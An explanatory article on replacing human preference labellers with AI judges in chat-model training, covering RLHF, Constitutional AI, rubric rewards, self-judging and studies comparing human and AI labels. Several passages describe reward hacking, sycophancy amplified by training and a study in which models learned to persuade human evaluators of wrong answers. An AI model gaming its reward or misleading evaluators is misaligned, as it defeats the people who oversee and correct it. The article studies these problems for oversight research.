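# Removing humans from preference labelling: effects on oversight and on checking the AI judge

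## What does it mean to take humans out of preference labelling?

Developers first train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is not reliably useful or safe. Later training teaches it to be both, and much of that training uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt the labeller judged better. At first people made these comparisons, many of them crowd workers on online platforms. AI models now make a large share of them.

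Taking humans out of preference labelling means that an AI, rather than a person, reads two answers and picks one. People may still decide what the model is for, write its principles and test the finished product. It is unclear whether they can still do these jobs well when no human reads the pairs.

### From a comparison to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual pipeline, which starts with imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to copy them. This approach is limited because good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like politeness or harmlessness there is often no single right answer to copy. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing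 an ideal one.

Developers collect comparisons between model answers. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, and the label records only that preference, not whether the reason was the name, the caution or the greater length.

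In later training the model will produce far more answers than people could compare, so developers fit a reward model to the labels, that is, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. They often take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that outputs words, and attach one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

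P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, the exponential term is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the labels people gave as probable as possible. If a labeller chose A, a reward model that scores A one point above B gave that choice a probability of 73%, and its penalty is 0.31, the negative natural logarithm of 0.73. If the model instead scores A one point below B, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all the labels.

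The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, and the labels don't establish what score makes an answer acceptable. Even when both answers are bad, one is still labelled as better. The basic formula also assumes that all labellers share one set of scores, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the reward model.

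Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Developers include this term because the reward model only approximates what people prefer. Without it, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. The score then rises while the policy gets no better at what the score was meant to measure.

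Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they calculate the reward from the policy's own probabilities. The implied reward of an answer is β × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model), where β has the same role as τ, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the developer subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The developer puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels. The labels serve the same purpose in both methods and can come from a person or a machine.

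### Constitutional AI

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model, the judge, supplies the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*. They point out that RLHF had already partly removed humans, since its reward comes from a model rather than from a person watching. They also replaced the human labels used to train the reward model, but only for harmlessness. In place of those labels they wrote 16 principles, which, together with a small number of worked examples, make up what they call a constitution.

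In the first stage, the model rewrites its own answers. Bai and colleagues began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then use a prewritten instruction to have the model identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hacking. They ran this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

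The second stage produces preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. The judge receives the conversation, the answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. One of the principles asks for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two options as the label, so they do not need a written verdict, and a label can be 80–20 instead of all or nothing. Such soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF.

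Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning typically committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited every probability to the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4, so the labels still showed which answer the judge favoured but hardly by how much. The researchers chose that range by comparing the results of several, so human judgement still influenced the labels.

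People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness labelled by the AI judge, so about 43% of the total came from people. The model that wrote the critiques had also been trained on human labels to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model could be made helpful without human labels too, using a lot of prompting, but they did not try it.

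### The reasons for the change, and the authors' own warning

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the method. First, AI systems already matched or beat people at some tasks, and people would need AI help to supervise them. Second, the labels from their earlier work had made models evasive, because workers were asked to choose the more harmless answer and an empty refusal is harmless. Third, they wanted training aims that a person can read, and nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. Fourth, they wanted to be able to change the objective faster. Under RLAIF, a developer edits a text and runs the judge again, whereas RLHF requires a new round of human comparisons.

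Cost is another reason, and probably a large one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statisticians' survey of the same title), Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a preference label at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. At those prices, the harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but a judge's bias, such as favouring long answers, remains however many labels it produces.

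The argument from readable aims needs qualifying because, although anyone can read 16 principles, an instruction to choose the less harmful answer decides few hard cases by itself. The rest depend on how the judge interprets the instruction. That interpretation comes from the judge's training, which is not written down as a list that people can read. Bai and colleagues concede something similar when they write that supervision by AI "means further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

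The paper's answer was to have the model reason in writing, so that people could inspect the grounds for a decision. Its own results weaken that answer somewhat. The written critiques in the first stage were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally better than the original responses. For larger models, asking for a rewrite without a critique scored almost as well. The paper keeps the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but text that makes so little difference to the outcome is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

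They attached two conditions to the approach. The supervising model's abilities must keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned with what people intend. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, and that may have failures nobody foresaw. One benefit is that fewer people would have to spend their days getting a model to produce harmful text.

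### What developers report now

Anthropic still uses a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced the previous version, a list of standalone principles, with a new text for Claude that explains its reasons at length. According to the company, Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and this data can be used to train future versions of Claude. The announcement does not give the number of rankings or their share of all preference labels.

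Other developers work with rubrics, which are checklists for particular prompts. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The answer must contain exactly five, each must come from a different culture and period, and further items cover style and clarity. A judge scores the answer on each item. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

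reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the score on one item and each w is that item's weight. If three items carry weights of 5, 3 and 1 and an answer meets only the first two, it earns 8 points out of 9. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object. The constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric adapts the criteria to a single prompt. In practice a language model often writes the rubric too, in which case people no longer draft the criteria or compare the answers.

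Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, describes a "self-judging mechanism" in its 2025 model K2 for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a research report. K2 acts as the critic, comparing its own answers in pairs against rubrics, some of which Moonshot's staff wrote. Throughout training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and competition coding.

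DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it dropped the conventional reward model. The policy itself scores answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek reports that this needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It trained specialist models for different domains, then merged more than ten of them into a single model by training it to imitate their outputs.

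Developers have not generally stopped using human labels. Lambert reports that NVIDIA combines human preference data from the company Scale AI with feedback from models. He also reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and are not open about their best recipes, so published documents may not show the mix of human and AI feedback they actually use.

### Where people remain

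People still write the principles, or at least approve them. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redo the work. Anthropic sought comments on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so this step is no longer purely human.

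People also choose the judge and set it up. They pick the model, write its instructions and examples, and decide how to turn its output into a label, for example by restricting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They also spot-check the trained models' responses. When Bai and colleagues trained some models for too long, the models began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, or became overly harsh. The reward could not have revealed this problem, because the models had learned to score well on it. The researchers reworded principles to steer the judge away from accusatory and over-reactive answers, and judged informally that the behaviour improved.

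Some human labelling continues too. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic states that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Finally, people still help test the finished models. Bai and colleagues removed people from the harmlessness labels but collected more than 18,000 human comparisons of the finished models and their intermediate versions to find out whether the method had worked. Anthropic now runs most of its evaluations in-house, some of them automated, and also considers external evaluators' findings when deciding whether to launch a model. But none of the remaining jobs involves reading both answers in every labelled pair, as people did under RLHF. Testers see only how the finished model does on the tests somebody thought to run, and spot-checkers see only a sample.

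### How close the judge is to the policy

Much depends on which model is the judge. A separate judge comes from a different model family than the policy. *Rubricon* (2026) is a clear example. It trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on scores from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It then tested the trained model on unseen health questions using rubrics written by experts, which brought human judgement back in. But Gemini applied those rubrics too. If Gemini regularly misreads some kind of answer, the policy could learn to exploit the misreading in training and get credit for it again in the test.

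A related judge shares ancestry with the policy, for instance because both descend from the same pretrained model or because one learned from the other's outputs. The judge in Constitutional AI is an example. Bai and colleagues call it "an independent model" in one sentence and attribute the labels to "the language model itself" in another. Both descriptions are partly right, because the judge was usually a pretrained model that stayed fixed, while the policy was a further-trained model from the same series. An earlier Claude that ranks answers for the training of a later one is also a related judge.

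In self-judging, the judge and the policy are the same model or copies of it. K2 and the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4 work this way, and so does self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from preference labels it produces itself. When the judge is a fixed outside model, its mistakes don't change during training, so a person who suspects one can go back and look for it. When the policy and judge share weights, each update that changes the answers can also change how they are judged. A developer can prevent this by freezing a copy of the model as the judge, but the copy has all the blind spots the policy had when it was copied.

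## What did human labellers contribute besides data?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that human labellers can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give independent evidence, or hold some authority as representatives of a wider population. An AI judge can produce labels that look much the same, but it is not equally suited to all three roles. Developers seldom say which role they want labellers to play. An instruction to choose the more helpful answer fits all three, so one dataset may mix labels from people who understood the task differently.

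*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests models with prompts in which legitimate principles conflict. In one, a parent who has only a high school diploma plans to homeschool and asks a chatbot for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, which go against the family's beliefs, but still prepares the children for college. One of OpenAI's models replied with a detailed outline that omitted both topics. Suppose a labeller has to choose between that answer and one that gives the same outline but warns that college biology builds on evolution.

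### Extension, evidence and authority

If labellers extend the designers' judgement, their task is to choose the answer the company would want. OpenAI treated its labellers this way in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Coyne, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers can overrule labels of this kind if they dislike them.

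An AI judge can take over most of this work and may do it better. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models followed a detailed written specification more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to fall back on intuition. The task was sorting conversations into categories, which is similar to preference labelling but not the same. But a judge can't supply a policy that the designers never formed. If OpenAI had no view about curricula that leave out evolution, a judge would still return a verdict. InstructGPT's labellers could raise edge cases with the researchers in a shared chat room, where a question could reveal a gap in the instructions. A developer could have the judge flag doubtful cases instead, but someone would have to review them.

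If labellers' judgements are evidence, the designers have a reason to consider them even when they disagree. Some of that evidence concerns facts, such as whether the outline would leave the children unprepared for college. A strong model probably knows more about college syllabuses than a typical crowd worker, so its judgement may well be better evidence here, but it is only one source. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98%. If a judge is also right 60% of the time but makes the same mistake every time, asking it eleven times leaves the accuracy at 60%. Real labellers share many errors too, so a crowd adds less than the theorem implies, but it does add something.

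Other evidence concerns what a community thinks, such as whether people find it acceptable for a chatbot to help with such a curriculum. Coyne points out that designers then want to estimate the spread of opinion, so they should keep the percentages and not reduce them to a yes or no. AI judges look weaker at capturing this spread. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that they tend to agree with one another more than people do and so may hide valuable disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues from the same year, which found that language models generally struggle to model how people disagree.

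*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that different models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided human coders. A developer who ran several models could therefore learn that a case is contested, though not who takes which side. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that separate pools of human annotators disagree a great deal about individual items, so "what people think" depends heavily on which people are asked. But with human labels, a critic can at least ask who was in the pool.

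If labellers hold authority, they decide whether a chatbot should help with a request at all, and their answer counts because of who they are. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election has a factual answer, but whether the model should give it is a political choice on which the public deserves a say. Coyne compares such labellers to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative group, and the designers have to accept their decisions as binding.

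An AI judge can't fill this role. It could predict how a representative group would vote, which is evidence of the group's opinion, but the group still wouldn't have decided anything. Few paid labellers ever had this authority, though. Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to select people for agreeing with the designers and also treat them as the public's representatives. Replacing InstructGPT's labellers with a judge would have taken nothing from the public in this respect, though it would have removed a group that OpenAI could have made representative.

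### Unlisted faults and visible disagreement

Human labellers also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. A labeller who relies on intuition can mark down a bad answer that breaks no written rule, although *Improving Labeling Consistency* counts substituting intuition for written rules as a failing, which it is when the task is to apply those rules. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts on eight factors and then interviewed them. One pointed out that a reply telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. The raters saw only one reply at a time, so no refinement of the rubric would have let them measure that harm, but they could still tell the researchers about it.

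An AI judge may also notice unlisted faults if its instructions leave room for them, but no person reads the pair to catch the ones it misses. Preference labels alone are also a poor way to report faults, because they record only which answer won. Written comments are better, and developers still pay for them. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic (inclined to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't). Their guide includes an instruction to escalate potential safety concerns.

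Disagreement among people can be useful if someone records it. One of Jafari and colleagues' factors was boundaries, or how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that the most lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the strictest gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Because the researchers published the separate ratings, another clinician can see the two standards and argue for one of them. If a single judge had scored the same replies 3, readers couldn't have seen the disagreement.

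Researchers often fail to keep such a record even when people do the labelling. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values, published from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the model should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people did the rating.

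Smart and colleagues also describe a turn towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers call people unreliable, expensive or slow and use automated raters or simulated people instead. They worry that this closes off ways of contesting the values that go into a model. They don't count how many papers had made the switch. The 79% is a rough figure, because their readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. If it is close to right, much of the loss happened before researchers turned to automated raters. A critic can't do much with preferences from an unknown number of unnamed people, although a researcher could in principle go back and ask those people what they meant.

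### The case against human labels

People reward flattery to some extent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the earlier evidence, including a study by Sharma and colleagues in which human preference data favoured answers that matched the user's views. The paper also proposes that prolonged strain changes what labellers reward, even when the user's beliefs aren't involved.

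*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how a weak preference for agreement can become a strong habit in the trained model. The effect depends largely on a covariance, namely whether the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view also tend to score higher. Under the training objective from the previous section (average reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting model), the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and each of these scores exactly 0.2 higher than every other answer. If τ is 0.1, each agreeing answer gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over the others, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 88%.

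In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study done at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured how strongly people prefer agreeable answers in three collections of human comparisons. They counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowd-worker data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true.

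When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreeable answers depended on who was judging. Labellers in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one (−2.3 points). Differences in the prompts and instructions may explain part of this, but the figures still count against the idea that human feedback in itself teaches models to flatter.

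An AI judge can also reward flattery, even under a well-meant rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a pipeline write pairs of rubrics around values such as empathy and social harmony, with one rubric emphasising the value and the other suppressing it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, against these rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the emphasising rubrics had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than the suppressing ones. The researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment does not show how often AI judges reward flattery.

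People also accept wrong answers that sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) demonstrated this in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answer was wrong. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right (the false-positive rate) grew much less than under the imperfect reward.

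That is a good argument against relying on human approval. It would be a weaker argument for using an AI judge, since a policy can learn to persuade that judge too. The reward that helped in the experiment was based on known answers and tests.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists calibrated together for 90 minutes before they started. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Disagreement was among the highest on replies about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a reliable label, and lowest on ADHD. The study used three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and another panel might agree more.

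Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because the psychiatrists who rated the responses held different but defensible views of good care. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." If that is right, a consistent AI judge would not fix the labels, because it would apply one view or some blend of several. Its consistency would also make the question of what good care is look settled. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores has a similar problem, since the average may match no psychiatrist's view.

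Some labellers don't do the job themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a second 404 Media article from September, reported that companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One anonymous contractor estimated that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have done it. An undisclosed AI label is arguably worse than a disclosed one, because the developer doesn't know which model made it or what instructions the model had.

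Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating answers, and a simple calculation supports this. If honest labellers prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time and someone reverses one label in twenty, the figure drops to about 71%, so the better answer still gets most of the votes. Careless and hostile labellers do limited damage as long as they are few and don't coordinate.

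### Would written principles be easier to dispute?

Defenders of AI feedback can reply with Bai and colleagues' point that people can read written principles but not a mass of labels. Caputo's legal essay *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that if the public can read the principles, it can also debate them and press for different ones. Caputo also says that one model would probably apply the principles more consistently than a changing group of tired people from different backgrounds, but acknowledges that a variety of human readings might represent the edge cases better.

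This reply seems right if published principles are compared with labels as developers have usually kept them. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never have written the curriculum can quote a published principle about factual accuracy and ask for a change, but would find nothing to point to in a set of comparisons.

The reply becomes stronger if the public writes the principles. In 2023 Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and reduced them to 75 principles. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it tended to promote good behaviour more than prohibit bad behaviour. According to Caputo, the model trained on it matched the original on performance benchmarks and was less biased.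 In Coyne's terms, the judge then extends the decisions of a representative body, so the principles supply some of the authority that no judge can hold.

However, such a project reflects the views of a majority rather than the whole public. Two groups of participants disagreed sharply over whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and the winning principles would govern the model for everyone, including users who had rejected them. Developers don't seem to have meaningfully adopted such efforts either, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers both this project and OpenAI's grants for similar experiments.

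*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens write and keep revising a constitution for publicly run models, which would give those models a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot claim. It reports that the text stayed stable even if half the citizens were malevolent, as long as people of good intent held 75% of the seats on the deliberating committee. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the proposal would still need a way to ensure that people of good intent hold that many seats.

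Even if rules are drafted ideally, judges can interpret them differently. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Any two models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers had built the prompts to force hard trade-offs, so judges would presumably agree more on everyday requests.

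o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about the homeschool curriculum. o3 passed the outline because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violates the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. A parent or biology teacher who had read the whole spec could not have predicted the verdict. Knowing that one judge is generally strict wouldn't have helped either, because the stricter judge here was the more lenient one in another case. When a user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, o3 objected that the answer lacked a financial disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed it.

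More detailed drafting can reduce such splits. *Improving Labeling Consistency* reports that detailed definitions for each category, applied by panels of models, cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real conversations. Most of the remaining disagreement came from ambiguous cases where more than one provision applied. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about contested terms such as "harmful". A judge has to pick one reading to produce a score, and even a fairly detailed rubric leaves borderline cases for it to decide. Agreement between models is limited reassurance, since they could all read a vague term the same way and differ from what the drafters meant.

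Coyne warns of developers who claim to defer to independent experts or the public while keeping much of the control, so that they seem less to blame. A company could do this with a constitution written by the public if it alone chose the AI judge and nobody outside the company saw the verdicts.

Outsiders would learn more from the judge's decisions on particular cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) suggests a way to find useful ones, because it measures a rule's ambiguity by how much different stakeholders would disagree about which concrete actions comply with it. Beside each principle, a developer could publish the judge's verdicts on actions that stakeholders would disagree about, and the people who wrote the principle could say whether the verdicts match what they meant.

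An AI judge would be easier to check in one respect than crowd workers, most of whom have since left. Anyone with access to the judge could give it the curriculum request again, with astronomy in place of evolution, and see whether the verdict changes. This is possible only if the developer names the judge model, discloses its instructions and keeps that version available.

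## Do AI labels train models as well as human labels do?

AI labels seem to train models as well as human labels do on ordinary requests, at least when the judge is a capable model and people rate the result. In the best-known comparisons, raters liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels, and found the ones trained on AI labels less harmful. But those experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and more recent work reports less favourable results for judges that get no human help.

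### The early comparisons

Bai and colleagues tested Constitutional AI by having crowd workers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. They converted these choices, which covered 24 versions of the models, into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which only the difference between two scores matters. At a given level of helpfulness, models trained for harmlessness on the AI judge's labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels. Both kinds had learned helpfulness from human labels, so the experiment didn't test whether AI labels could replace human ones for helpfulness.

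The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because they were Anthropic's older labels, which had often rewarded evasion. The workers who tested the finished models had a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why the human-labelled model's harmlessness score fell late in training. That model kept improving on a separate measure, which used another model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation. A fairer test would have used human labels collected under the new instruction.

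Google researchers ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). They took existing collections of human comparisons and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs again. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each to train a policy from a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For the first two tasks, the percentages below show how often raters preferred the first policy to the second. For harmlessness, they show the share of answers that raters considered harmless.

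| Task | Comparison or policy | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels vs starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels vs starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | AI labels vs starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Human labels vs starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | AI labels vs human labels | 52% | 50% |
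| Harmlessness | Starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmlessness | Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmlessness | AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The length adjustment estimates what raters would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. Raters tend to like longer answers, and both trained policies wrote longer summaries. The adjustment therefore matters most for summaries, where it removes more than half of the trained policies' advantage over the starting model. But it hardly changes the comparison between human and AI labels.

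The gap in harmlessness is large and statistically significant. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, which also supplied the human labels in Constitutional AI, so AI labels outperformed largely the same human judgements in both experiments. Evasiveness probably doesn't explain the second result, since raters would presumably have counted an evasive answer as harmless.

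Lee and colleagues also tried a much weaker judge, PaLM 2 XS, which was the same size as the policy. It agreed with human labellers on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it picked the same position 56% of the time, so they averaged its judgements over both orders. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. The rate for the policy trained with the larger judge was 71%, which was not significantly better (p = 0.07), and after the length adjustment both figures were 59%. In a further run on helpfulness, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy and scored each answer directly from 1 to 10, with no separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

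So a judge can disagree with people quite often and still be useful for training. The reward models are further evidence of this. Those fitted to AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those fitted to human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness). Yet raters judged the policies trained with them to be as good or better. The test favoured the human labels because the held-out choices came from the same source, but the results are still a reason not to judge labels only by how well a reward model predicts people's choices.

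### Did the labels help, or the stronger model behind them?

A large judge contains knowledge that a small policy lacks, and preference labels are only one way to transfer it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe for open models, in which developers first trained the policy to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step generally raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points.

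The researchers then had GPT-4 write the answers for the first step as well. Policies that only imitated GPT-4 matched or beat those that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then trained on GPT-4's labels. Training on GPT-4's labels after imitating GPT-4 brought little or no gain. The same pattern appeared when Claude provided both the answers and the labels, and with several families of base model. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from making up for the weak answers used in the first step.

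They illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem with 100 answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If a judge compares only pairs of the student's answers, even perfect labels can't reward excellent answers the student never produces. Imitating the teacher shows the student those answers directly. Labels would work better if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile.

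GPT-4 or Claude, not people, rated these models, and the judge had helped to train the policies it scored. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, which makes their poor results more surprising. But a judge may also favour text that resembles its own, which would have helped the models trained by imitation.

This does not seem to undermine Lee and colleagues' result entirely, because AI labels helped even when their judge was no larger than the policy. But their summarisation policy had started by imitating summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the trained policies to those summaries about 80% of the time, whether the labels came from humans or AI, so the starting answers were weak in that study too. Both policies had the same starting point, so the comparison between human and AI labels stands, but a better starting point might have left less for either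 kind of label to improve.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The recent studies address narrower questions than Lee and colleagues did. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI started with a reward model trained on a cleaned dataset, then added public preference pairs of uncertain quality, varying who checked them. When language models alone checked the pairs, the average score on reward-model benchmarks rose by 0.1 points over the initial model's, which may be chance. It rose by 2.3 points when people checked them.

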